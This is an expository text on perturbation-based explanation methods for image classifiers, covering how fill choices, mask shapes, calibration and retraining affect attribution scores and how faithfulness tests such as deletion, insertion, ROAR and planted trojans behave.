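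Blacking out scattered squares can lower a classifier's accuracy more than hiding the object. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) gradually blacked out image patches and averaged a ResNet-50's accuracy as more patches were hidden. The average was 34% when they hid the most relevant patches first and 18% when they hid patches at random. They explain that relevant patches tend to lie together, while scattered black squares look like a crossword.

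LIME depends on partly covered images, so the colour used to cover them affects its scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones did.

They also tried the ablation test, which hides the regions an explanation ranks highest and counts how many predictions change. They tested ResNet-50 with its own LIME explanations, those of another ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of the transformer, and random ones. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. Black patches changed so many labels wherever they were placed that the test could not have distinguished a good explanation from a bad one, so this result does not prove that the real explanations were worthless.

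Agarwal and Nguyen report a real counterpart to the grey corner in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). They moved a 53-pixel grey square across 1,000 photographs. Even when the square was outside the box around the object, it changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average. Filling the same square with realistic generated content reduced the change to 0.04.

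In medicine, such an error could hide a disease. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". After black patches cover irrelevant parts of the scan, the label becomes "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. To measure the bias over many images, they calculate

Σ q_c · log(q_c / p_c),

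where the sum runs over all classes, p_c is the share of original images that the classifier assigns to class c, and q_c is the share after a random edit. If the share of scans labelled "tumor" falls from 50% to 10%, the result is about 0.37.

A high value is not always a fault, because random patches sometimes cover the tumour itself, and a scan with no visible tumour should look healthy. A value of zero does not prove the edit is harmless either. If the classifier labelled half the scans "tumor" and half "healthy", and the edit flipped every label, the shares would not change and the value would be zero.

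### No fill is neutral for every image

Changing the colour does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues also tried the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and got similar results.

Replacing pixels with black does not necessarily have a neutral effect on the output. Black may seem a natural choice because an input of zero adds nothing to a weighted sum, but networks also add constants in their layers. Zero also may not mean black. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments it means grey, because the program subtracts the average colour before it runs the classifier.

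No fixed colour can be neutral for every image. If a region already has the colour of the fill, hiding it changes nothing, so its occlusion score is 0 even if the classifier relies on it. A fixed fill may also add information instead of removing it, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. The colour can be evidence for another class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered prairie grouse with black, ResNet-50 often labelled the pictures "black grouse", and it labelled covered bee-eaters as kites or vultures.

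Blur has the opposite weakness, because it can leave too much of the original. It caused less missingness bias than plain colours in Jain and colleagues' experiments, but people could still roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred photographs. When Agarwal and Nguyen completely blurred 2,000 photographs, the classifier they tested still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. A region can therefore get a low importance score under blur simply because the classifier still recognises it.

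### Leaving patches out

A vision transformer can drop the tokens of hidden patches, so the patches need no fill. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and most labels stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing. When a label did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. Training the transformer on incomplete images made little difference, which suggests that it already handled missing tokens fairly well.

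The ablation test also worked on the transformer. Removing the regions that its own LIME explanations marked as important changed the most predictions, followed by removing those marked by the explanations of a second transformer trained from a different start. Using ResNet-50's explanations or random ones changed few predictions. These results are better evidence than the perfect agreement between the transformer's explanations across fill colours, which was inevitable because dropped tokens have no colour.

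Some of the improvement comes from the type of network, because transformers were also less biased than ResNet-50 when black covered the patches. Dropping tokens worked even better. But a token is either present or absent, so searches that adjust a mask in small steps, such as Fong and Vedaldi's, cannot use token dropping.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, drop tokens to look for classifiers that rely on the background. They remove each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They divide the average fall for tokens outside the box around the object by the average fall for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the background matters more than the object. They found that networks with the same architecture relied on the background to very different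 degrees depending on how they were trained, and that watermarks were one common source of misleading evidence.

Like occlusion, dropping one token at a time misses evidence that other tokens duplicate. Kang and colleagues also say that an incomplete set of tokens remains within the model's natural input space. That is true in that the network accepts such a set, but ordinary training uses complete images, so each transformer needs to be tested for how well it handles missing tokens.

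Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a similar method for convolutional networks. At every layer, it erases the values in the hidden area and fills a narrow strip along the edge with averages of neighbouring visible values, so that the filters do not react to an artificial border. With half the patches hidden at random, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of more than 70%. The method needs access to the network's internal layers. It also treats an output as visible if any of its inputs was visible, so the hidden area shrinks from layer to layer and may disappear completely if it is small.

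### Filling the gap with generated content

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the usual fills with the output of an inpainter, a generator trained to complete damaged photographs. The inpainter takes an image and a mask and fills in the hidden area with something plausible. They added it to occlusion, LIME and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's search without changing the formulas.

To test whether the inpainter removes the evidence, they filled the exact outline of the bird in 1,000 photographs. An Inception-v3 network classified 92.3% of the originals correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with generated content and 4.4% with noise. The inpainter therefore removed more evidence than blur or grey did, but noise lowered accuracy further. Noise might have confused the network as well as hiding the bird, so low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a fill only removed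 evidence.

LIME's heat maps changed less between random seeds when the inpainter filled the removed regions than when they were filled with grey. The classifier gave about a fifth of LIME's grey-filled images one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). Its labels were spread almost evenly when the fill was generated.

Running the inpainter for every mask adds computation, and it works only for gaps like those it learned to fill. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter could replace a bird with background, but when they kept the bird and asked for a new background, it painted feathers and beaks around the bird. That makes it a poor choice for testing sufficient regions, because the test keeps a small part of the image and replaces the rest.

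A better inpainter can make the edited image look natural, but it can also restore the evidence that the edit was supposed to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if a mask hides a dog's snout, a generator may paint a new snout there, because that is the most likely completion.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "bird" exactly when it detects a head, and ignores the wing. If the head is hidden, the generator paints a new one 90% of the time when the wing is visible and 10% of the time when it is not. Hiding only the head then lowers the average score from 1 to 0.9, even though the classifier relies only on the head. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the head and 0.4 for the wing. The wing gets credit because showing it makes the generator more likely to paint a head.

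These numbers correctly measure how much each visible part reveals about the likely label, but they do not show which part the classifier uses. A plain fill can introduce false evidence. A more realistic fill does not always make the explanation more faithful, because it can restore true evidence.

### The shape of the mask as evidence

Even a fill with a harmless colour can reveal what it hides. A grey area in the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, define this problem in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the edited image, then

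I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is all the information the edited image gives about the class. The first term on the right is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and the second is what the mask gives by itself. The last term is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the edited image. If the fill makes the mask easy to recognise, the last term is zero, and all the mask's information about the class counts as information in the image. Rong and colleagues call this class information leakage.

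In a simple example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A mask that hides the object perfectly still reveals the answer, because the hole is where the object was.

A mask that marks the pixels an explanation method rates as important can itself reveal the class of an image. In a test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was trained only on such masks from various explanation methods, without any pixels from the photographs. It identified the class with an accuracy of up to almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete photographs. This does not show that an ordinary classifier would use the information in a mask, since this network was trained on masks.

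Balasubramanian and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by covering each object with a mask of exactly its own shape, then cutting the mask into four pieces and moving each piece to the opposite corner. The pieces cover the same total area, but their shape reveals little about the object. With black or grey fill, breaking up the mask made much less difference for sunglasses and obelisks than with layer masking. This suggests that ResNet-50 had already been using the intact outline as evidence. Colour may have contributed, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

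Such leaks can make a classifier seem to rely on the background. If it still answers "sunglasses" after grey has covered the sunglasses, we might conclude that it recognised the face around them, when it actually recognised their outline. A rectangular mask would hide the outline, but it might also cover the nose and ears, which we may want to leave visible.

To make the mask hard to detect, Rong and colleagues replace each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one). When the neighbours are hidden too, they solve the equations for all the hidden pixels together, then add a little noise. A network trained to detect filled pixels found fixed-colour fills almost without error but had much more difficulty with this fill. The method is quick because it needs no generator, but it relies on neighbouring pixels being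 similar, so it can only fill a large gap with a smooth patch.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses Rong and colleagues' procedure because the shape formed by the removed pixels can leak information.

### Training on masked images

If black squares confuse a classifier because it has never seen them, we can add them to its training images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. Hiding patches then changed far fewer of the model's predictions, and the ablation test could distinguish explanations of those predictions from random ones.

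The training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Its main drawback, as with sufficient subset training, is that it produces a different classifier. Jain and colleagues warn that an explanation of the new classifier may not apply to the original.

Training on masked images also doesn't stop a network from using the shape of the mask. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiments, a ResNet-50 trained with grey squares handled grey fill well but still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths. The risk is greater when the training masks depend on the image. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a network retrained on such images can learn the association between mask and label. Random masks avoid this because they contain no information about the class.

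In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 classifier together. They fill hidden areas with random noise that has the same average and spread of values as the image, which keeps the edited image closer to the original than a flat colour would. Training rewards masks that hide much of the image, have smooth shapes and still allow a correct prediction. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly.

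| Images | Ordinary ResNet-18, complete images | New classifier, complete images | New classifier, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.2 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Lung CT | 72.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Brain MRI | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The loss of accuracy is small except on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. On photographs with a new background pasted in, the masked version was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (60.0% against 57.2%). But all the experiments use this type of noise, so they don't show whether it works better than grey.

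The mask generator processes the whole image before hiding part of it, so the choice of which pixels to leave visible could itself reveal the class, as could the choice of pixels that Carter and colleagues used for retraining. Evidence from the hidden pixels would then be attributed to the visible ones. Formby and colleagues' claim that the masks guarantee which information the classifier receives is therefore too strong. Training another network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would show how much information the mask shapes contain.

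### Correcting the classifier's outputs

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs on edited images. Decker, Tresp and Buettner introduced ReCalX, a method for doing this, in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) and developed it further in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025). They want the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that predictions with a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time.

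ReCalX divides all the classifier's raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the classifier less confident. The right temperature depends on how much of the image is hidden, so ReCalX learns a separate one for each range, such as 0 to 10% or 10 to 20%. In the experiments, 200 labelled images with ten random masks for each range were enough to learn these temperatures.

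On ResNet50 with zero fill, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. A single temperature learned from complete images was less reliable and raised the largest error on a vision transformer from 0.262 to 0.306. ReCalX also made LIME and Kernel SHAP heat maps more stable under small changes to the image. In the earlier paper, it brought heat maps closer to the regions people consider important, which is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the classifier.

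Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on how far an explanation can differ from the one a perfectly calibrated classifier would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared difference between the importance scores is no more than

2 · (largest calibration error) + √(8 · log(1/δ)).

For 95% certainty, the second term alone is about 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their average squared difference cannot exceed 4. At this level of certainty, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing about Shapley values, even if the calibration error is zero. The support for ReCalX comes from the experiments.

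ReCalX cannot help with the grey corner. If the raw scores are 4 for "envelope" and 2 for "dog", and there are no other classes, "envelope" has a probability of 88%. Dividing both scores by a temperature of 4 reduces this to 62% but leaves "envelope" ahead, because dividing every score by the same positive number never changes their order. The corner therefore remains the smallest edit that flips the prediction. Decker and colleagues deliberately keep the predicted class unchanged because they want to explain the original classifier.

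Sridhar and colleagues use a correction that can change the predicted label. Their method, MCal, replaces the raw scores z with Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. It learns W and b from pairs of complete and edited images, so that the corrected prediction for the edited image matches the original prediction for the complete one. In their tests on medical data, MCal reduced missingness bias and often did as well as retraining or better. They conclude that the bias is often superficial, since a linear correction of the outputs can remove much of it.

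MCal's training target is questionable, however. If a mask covers the whole tumor, the correct answer for the edited scan might well be "healthy", but MCal still learns from the label "tumor". This can partly undo the effect of removing real evidence. A method that perfectly restored the original label after every edit would have no missingness bias, but it would make every region look irrelevant.

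### When strange inputs are a fair test

Some people would say that if a network labels a dog covered with black squares "crossword puzzle", an explanation should report this behavior rather than correct for it.

This is right when the question is about the edited images themselves. Anyone could make the imaginary dog classifier output "envelope" by putting a grey sticker in front of the camera, and researchers already work on defences against attacks that change only a small area of an image. The same view applies to any system that regularly receives partly covered images, such as those with dirt on the lens or bars over faces. In all these cases, the corner is a real weakness, and a repair used only for the explanation would hide it.

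An explanation based on edited images can be wrong about why a classifier gave an ordinary photograph its label, because the classifier may use different evidence once the image has been edited. Sridhar and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to hide a model's use of race or gender.

For example, a classifier could label complete portraits "smiling" whenever they contain a copyright tag, but use the mouth whenever any patch is flat grey. For a portrait of a smiling person that contains the tag, an exhaustive search over grey masks would find that hiding the mouth always removes the label and hiding the tag never does. These results would all be true, but the classifier uses the mouth only in the masked images and labels the unedited portrait by its tag.

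## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers don't have a list of the features a real network relied on, so they can't check an explanation against the right answer. In most tests, they edit the image as the explanation suggests and run the classifier again, which raises the same problems with fills. In other tests, they retrain the network, or plant a cue in it so that they know what the explanation should identify.

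### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common tests together with RISE. The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important.
2. Replace the top feature with fill and record the score of the original class. Replace the second as well, and continue until only fill is left.
3. Plot the recorded scores and calculate the area under the curve.

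With d equal steps, the area is the average of the d recorded scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines it this way for insertion. A small deletion area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts with only fill and reveals features in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose an explanation of the four-patch image ranks the head first, then the wing, the tail and the sky. Hiding the head alone doesn't change the label, but hiding the head and wing together does. The deletion scores are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the area is 0.25. The table shows four other rankings.

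| Ranking of patches | Deletion scores | Deletion area | Insertion scores | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The ranking 3, 1, 4, 2 places the sky above the tail and still gets the best possible result on both tests, because the label is already fixed by the time either test reaches those two patches.

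The deletion test measures comprehensiveness over a whole ranking of features instead of a single set, and the insertion test does the same for sufficiency, so the two tests check different claims.

### Testing with the edits that produced the explanation

Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game searches for a small mask that lowers the classifier's score as much as possible. If a deletion test with a similar fill then shows a large drop in the score, this confirms that the search worked but adds little evidence that the classifier relied on those pixels in the unedited photograph.

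The dog on the lawn shows how such a test can favor the wrong explanation. One explanation ranks the top right corner first and then the six dog patches, and another ranks the dog patches first and then the corner. With grey fill, the corner-first explanation has a deletion area of 0, because the label changes at once, and an insertion area of 0.98. The dog-first explanation has a deletion area of 5/49, or 0.10, and an insertion area of 0.88, so the wrong explanation scores better on both tests. With a fill that has no effect of its own, the dog-first explanation scores better on both, with a deletion area of 0.10 against 0.12 and an insertion area of 1.00 against 0.98.

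If faithfulness means the area under these curves, one can train a network to maximise it, as Møller and colleagues do. Their explainer, Ra-NEM, takes the inner activations of a fixed classifier as input and gives every pixel an importance score. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels and fills the rest with blur, zeros or noise. Training rewards the explainer if the classifier still gives the original class a high probability.

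On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and Ra-NEM was about 3,000 times faster. The test used blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, both of which were among the three fills used in training. Møller and colleagues repeated the test on one classifier with each of the three fills. Ra-NEM scored higher than RISE with all three, but its lead was 0.20 with zeros and only 0.06 with blur.

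Ra-NEM suits someone who wants a ranking that restores the score quickly, but its large area under the curve isn't separate evidence that the ranking is right about the unedited image. A check that needs no fill is to scramble the classifier's weights and see whether the explanation changes. Ra-NEM and RISE both passed this check. For Ra-NEM, the correlation between the maps before and after scrambling was only 0.05, so it doesn't merely outline the object.

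Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much it helps to use the same fill for the explanation and the test. They calculated Shapley values with four fills and tested each version with the same four fills, using two measures. The version whose fill matched the test came first in six of the eight comparisons and a very close second in the other two. On their main measure, where a random ranking scores 0 and the maximum is 1, Shapley values scored 0.47 with a matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. The best other method scored 0.35, so matching fills explain only part of the lead that Shapley values have.

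### How the fill and the order of removal change the ranking

In their main experiment, Blücher and colleagues ranked several explanation methods under 40 set-ups, combining five fills, four numbers of segments and two versions of ResNet50. Most of the methods used the network's gradients or inner activations. In each set-up, the researchers removed the most important segments first, then repeated the test removing the least important first. With the same fill, removing the least important first produces the same edited images as insertion, in reverse order.

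The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most important segments were removed first, and 23 when the least important were. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the original. When pieces of other photographs replaced the removed segments, it was the best of three well-known methods with the most important segments removed first and the worst with the least important removed first. When a diffusion model generated the replacements, Integrated Gradients was the worst in the first case and the best in the second. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone could make any method look best by choosing the right set-up.

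Part of the disagreement comes from how strongly the fill disrupts the classifier. If a harsh fill gives an average deletion area of 0.2 when segments are removed in random order, even a perfect explanation can lower that area by at most 0.2, which leaves deletion little room to separate good explanations from bad ones. Removing the segments in the opposite order can raise the area by up to 0.8.

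Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the area measured with the most important segments first from the area measured with the least important first, so that R cancels out. This reduced the number of different rankings to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. But a consistent measure can still favour the wrong explanation. For the dog with grey fill, the explanation that starts with the corner scores 0.98, while the one that starts with the dog scores 0.78.

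### What a low deletion score measures

Chockler and colleagues, who developed ReX, argue that a low deletion score can reflect the model and the image more than the quality of the explanation. ReX's map for a photograph of a starfish had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32, which looks poor. The photograph contained four separate regions that were each enough for the model to assign the label, so its confidence stayed high until deletion had damaged all four. A photograph of a bison with only one such region had a deletion score of 0.1.

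This is convincing when one compares different images. In the four-patch image, for example, no ranking can have a deletion area below 0.25. It is less convincing as a defence when two methods explain the same images. On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50, ReX averaged 0.34 for deletion and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, averaged 0.10. A much lower score was clearly possible. ReX was far ahead on insertion, by 1.11 to 0.65. (Scores can exceed 1 because Chockler and colleagues divide by the classifier's confidence on the complete image, and some partial images score higher.)

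The same experiment gives a better reason to distrust deletion. Kernel SHAP scored 0.25 for insertion and 0.26 for deletion. A random ranking also scores about equally on the two tests, because both then hide, on average, the same amounts of randomly chosen pixels. Kernel SHAP therefore ranked pixels hardly better than chance, yet its deletion score was better than ReX's. Scattered filled pixels probably spoil an image wherever they are, and this damage improves the deletion score.

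Chockler and colleagues prefer to judge explanations by insertion and by the size of the region that restores the label. These measures suit ReX, though, because it also builds its regions by adding pixels until the label returns.

### Pitfalls in a breast MRI study

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested explanations of a transformer that sorts breast scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They used 116 test scans, 57% of which the classifier labelled correctly. They deleted patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of removing them, including attention masking, which blocks attention to the patches and needs no fill. The table gives deletion areas for explanations of a particular class.

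| How patches were removed | Random order | Best method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With black fill, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test could hardly distinguish any of them from a random order. This fill was far darker than anything in the test scans. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the random-looking results to fixed fill values and recommend attention masking. But filling with the darkest value in each scan separated the methods almost as well as attention masking did, so the extreme value may have been the main problem.

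The paper also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill, but the evidence for this is weaker. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout each ranked first with some fills, but their confidence intervals overlapped for every fill. The paper also gives two different attention-masking scores for one method, GMAR (0.412 and 0.445), which is another reason to give small differences little weight.

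Another pitfall is comparing maps made for one class with maps that are the same for every class, such as plain attention maps. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to that of the random order. A comparison between Grad-CAM and a plain attention map therefore partly reflects the fact that only Grad-CAM's map was made for the predicted class. Even a map made for one class may not show what separates that class from a similar one, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion do not measure whether it does.

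### Retraining the classifier or using a gentler fill

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid unfamiliar images with the ROAR (remove and retrain) test. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the edited images, and measures its accuracy. The further the accuracy falls, the better the explanation. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several explanation methods scored close to random rankings.

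Such a result is hard to interpret because the new network can learn to use whatever evidence is left. Suppose the birds in a dataset can be identified perfectly from either their heads or their wings, and the original classifier uses only heads. One explanation correctly marks the heads and another marks the sky. Whichever region is removed, a new network can still reach perfect accuracy by using the wings. ROAR therefore gives both explanations the same bad result, because it measures how much information the dataset contains outside the marked region. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object more generally, in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, that retraining changes the function the explanation was supposed to describe.

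ROAD (remove and debias) keeps the original classifier and hides pixels by replacing them with averages of their neighbours, using Rong and colleagues' method. Yang and colleagues still count ROAD among the tests that feed the classifier unusual images.

Whether a fill is unusual depends on the network. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks that differed only in their training. Filling segments with a plain colour badly disrupted one network, while the other often still gave the correct class with high confidence. Of the five fills, content from a diffusion model consistently kept the original class's score highest. On a vision transformer, filling segments with this content also had much the same effect as leaving them out.

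A high average score under random removal is not enough to show that the classifier's outputs are reliable, although Blücher and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are. The score also stays high when the fill leaves evidence in place or restores it, so an edit that changed nothing would make the outputs look most reliable.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can create a known answer by training a network to respond to a cue they choose, instead of relying on boxes that people draw around objects.

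In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such cues, called trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. For some trojans, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the labels of those images. When a smiley face was pasted into a test photograph, the trained network labeled the photograph "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

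One study ran 16 methods that score pixels or regions on images containing a pasted trigger, and measured how well each method's map of scores matched the trigger's position. Most methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and never uses the classifier. The test conditions were favourable, since someone looking for an unknown fault may have no image containing the trigger.

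Yang and colleagues also plant triggers, but they test an explanation by replacing the pixels it marks with the corresponding pixels from the clean photograph. If the explanation marks the whole trigger, this restores the clean photograph and leaves no grey patches. This solves the problem of what to fill the marked pixels with, but only because the experimenters have a clean copy of every image.

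Chockler and colleagues did the reverse and planted something irrelevant. They added black patches to ImageNet photographs without changing a ResNet50's label, and measured how much of each explanation lay outside the patch. That share was 97% for ReX, 92% for Kernel SHAP, 89% for LIME and 88% for RISE. Kernel SHAP's regions covered two thirds of the image and its ranking was close to random, so 92% is probably about what chance would give. If so, only ReX avoided the patches, while LIME and RISE marked them slightly more often than chance. Methods that use black fill have an unfair advantage in this test, because covering a black patch with black changes nothing.

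Success with planted cues also may not carry over to ordinary ones. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn trojans particularly strongly. A trigger usually sits in one place, while the evidence for "bird" may be spread over several redundant parts. The trigger's position is sometimes only part of the correct answer. One planted cue, a green star, produces the label "orangutan" only in pictures of wallets. A map that marks both the star and the wallet would be right, but would match the star's position less well than one that marks only the star.

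### When importance scores are no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine whether someone who sees only the importance scores can tell how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in a feature. They prove that, for a large family of methods, no rule for reading the scores can be guaranteed to beat guessing.

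The family contains every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its importance scores add up to the classifier's output for the original image minus its average output for a set of baseline images. With a single fill image z, this difference is f(x) − f(z). A method is linear if, whenever the classifier's output is a sum of functions of one feature each, the method gives every feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole classifier.

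A one-pixel image is enough to show the problem. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, and the fill is black (0). The table gives the outputs of three classifiers.

| Classifier | Brightness 0 (fill) | 0.4 | 0.5 (original) | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Falling | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Any complete method must give the pixel an importance score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in all three cases. Brightening the pixel slightly raises one classifier's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged, so the score cannot distinguish these cases. If the classifier whose output rises gave 0 for black instead of 0.5, the score would be 0.5, although the classifier would behave the same near the original.

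The general proof does this with many features. It fixes any desired behaviour near the original image and then bends the function further away until the importance score takes any chosen value. Networks with ReLU units can represent such functions. Now take any rule that uses the scores to decide between "rising" and "falling". Let its specificity be its lowest chance of being right among all rising classifiers, and its sensitivity the lowest among all falling ones. The theorem states that

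specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't imply that trained networks behave that way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of three small image datasets and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing, as the theorem would suggest. But plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did no better on images. On tabular data, these three sometimes did much better than guessing. Perhaps a single pixel has too little effect on an image classifier for any of these methods to detect.

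A score near zero does not necessarily mean "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published analysis of cancer trials that used near-zero Shapley values to conclude that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

### Which perturbation methods the theorems cover

Shapley values are complete and linear, so the theorem covers them. It also covers Kernel SHAP to the extent that Kernel SHAP's estimates are accurate. LIME, RISE and occlusion are not complete. A complete method's scores for the four-patch image must add up to 1, but LIME's add up to 1.25, RISE's to 3.125 and occlusion's to 0. Flipping edits and sufficient regions are not importance scores. Bilodeau and colleagues mention RISE and Fong and Vedaldi's masks among methods that work better than SHAP in many experiments, but add that nobody has proved when these methods are reliable.

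The theorem's conclusion also holds for occlusion, although the theorem doesn't formally cover it. The functions in the proof contain no interactions between features, and for such functions occlusion gives exactly the same scores as Shapley values with the same fill. For example, the rising, flat and falling classifiers all have an occlusion score of 0. Replacing a pixel with black therefore can't show how a classifier responds to small changes in the pixel's brightness, whichever method is used.

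### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then run the classifier on images that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, for example, one can try random values in that range and see whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the input, and p features vary over a range of width δ, then n runs detect a real effect with a probability of at least

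1 − (1 − (2ε / Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs are enough for a 90% chance of detection for one pixel. Ten pixels take about 22,000 runs, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000, and 20 pixels take about 210 million. The method also requires a value for L, which is hard to obtain for a deep network. Adversarial examples suggest that L may be large. With L = 10, ten pixels would take about 220 trillion runs.

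Edit-based methods are well suited to following this advice, because each edit directly tests how the classifier responds to a change. To find out whether a hospital's watermark affects a diagnosis, an auditor can run the classifier on each scan with and without the watermark and compare the results. The auditor needs no importance score, and the fill is what the scan looks like without the watermark.

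The advice helps much less when an auditor has no specific suspicion to test, because the number of possible questions grows as fast as the number of masks. It also doesn't provide the realistic images needed to answer questions about the scene, such as whether the classifier would still label the image "bird" if the bird had no tail.
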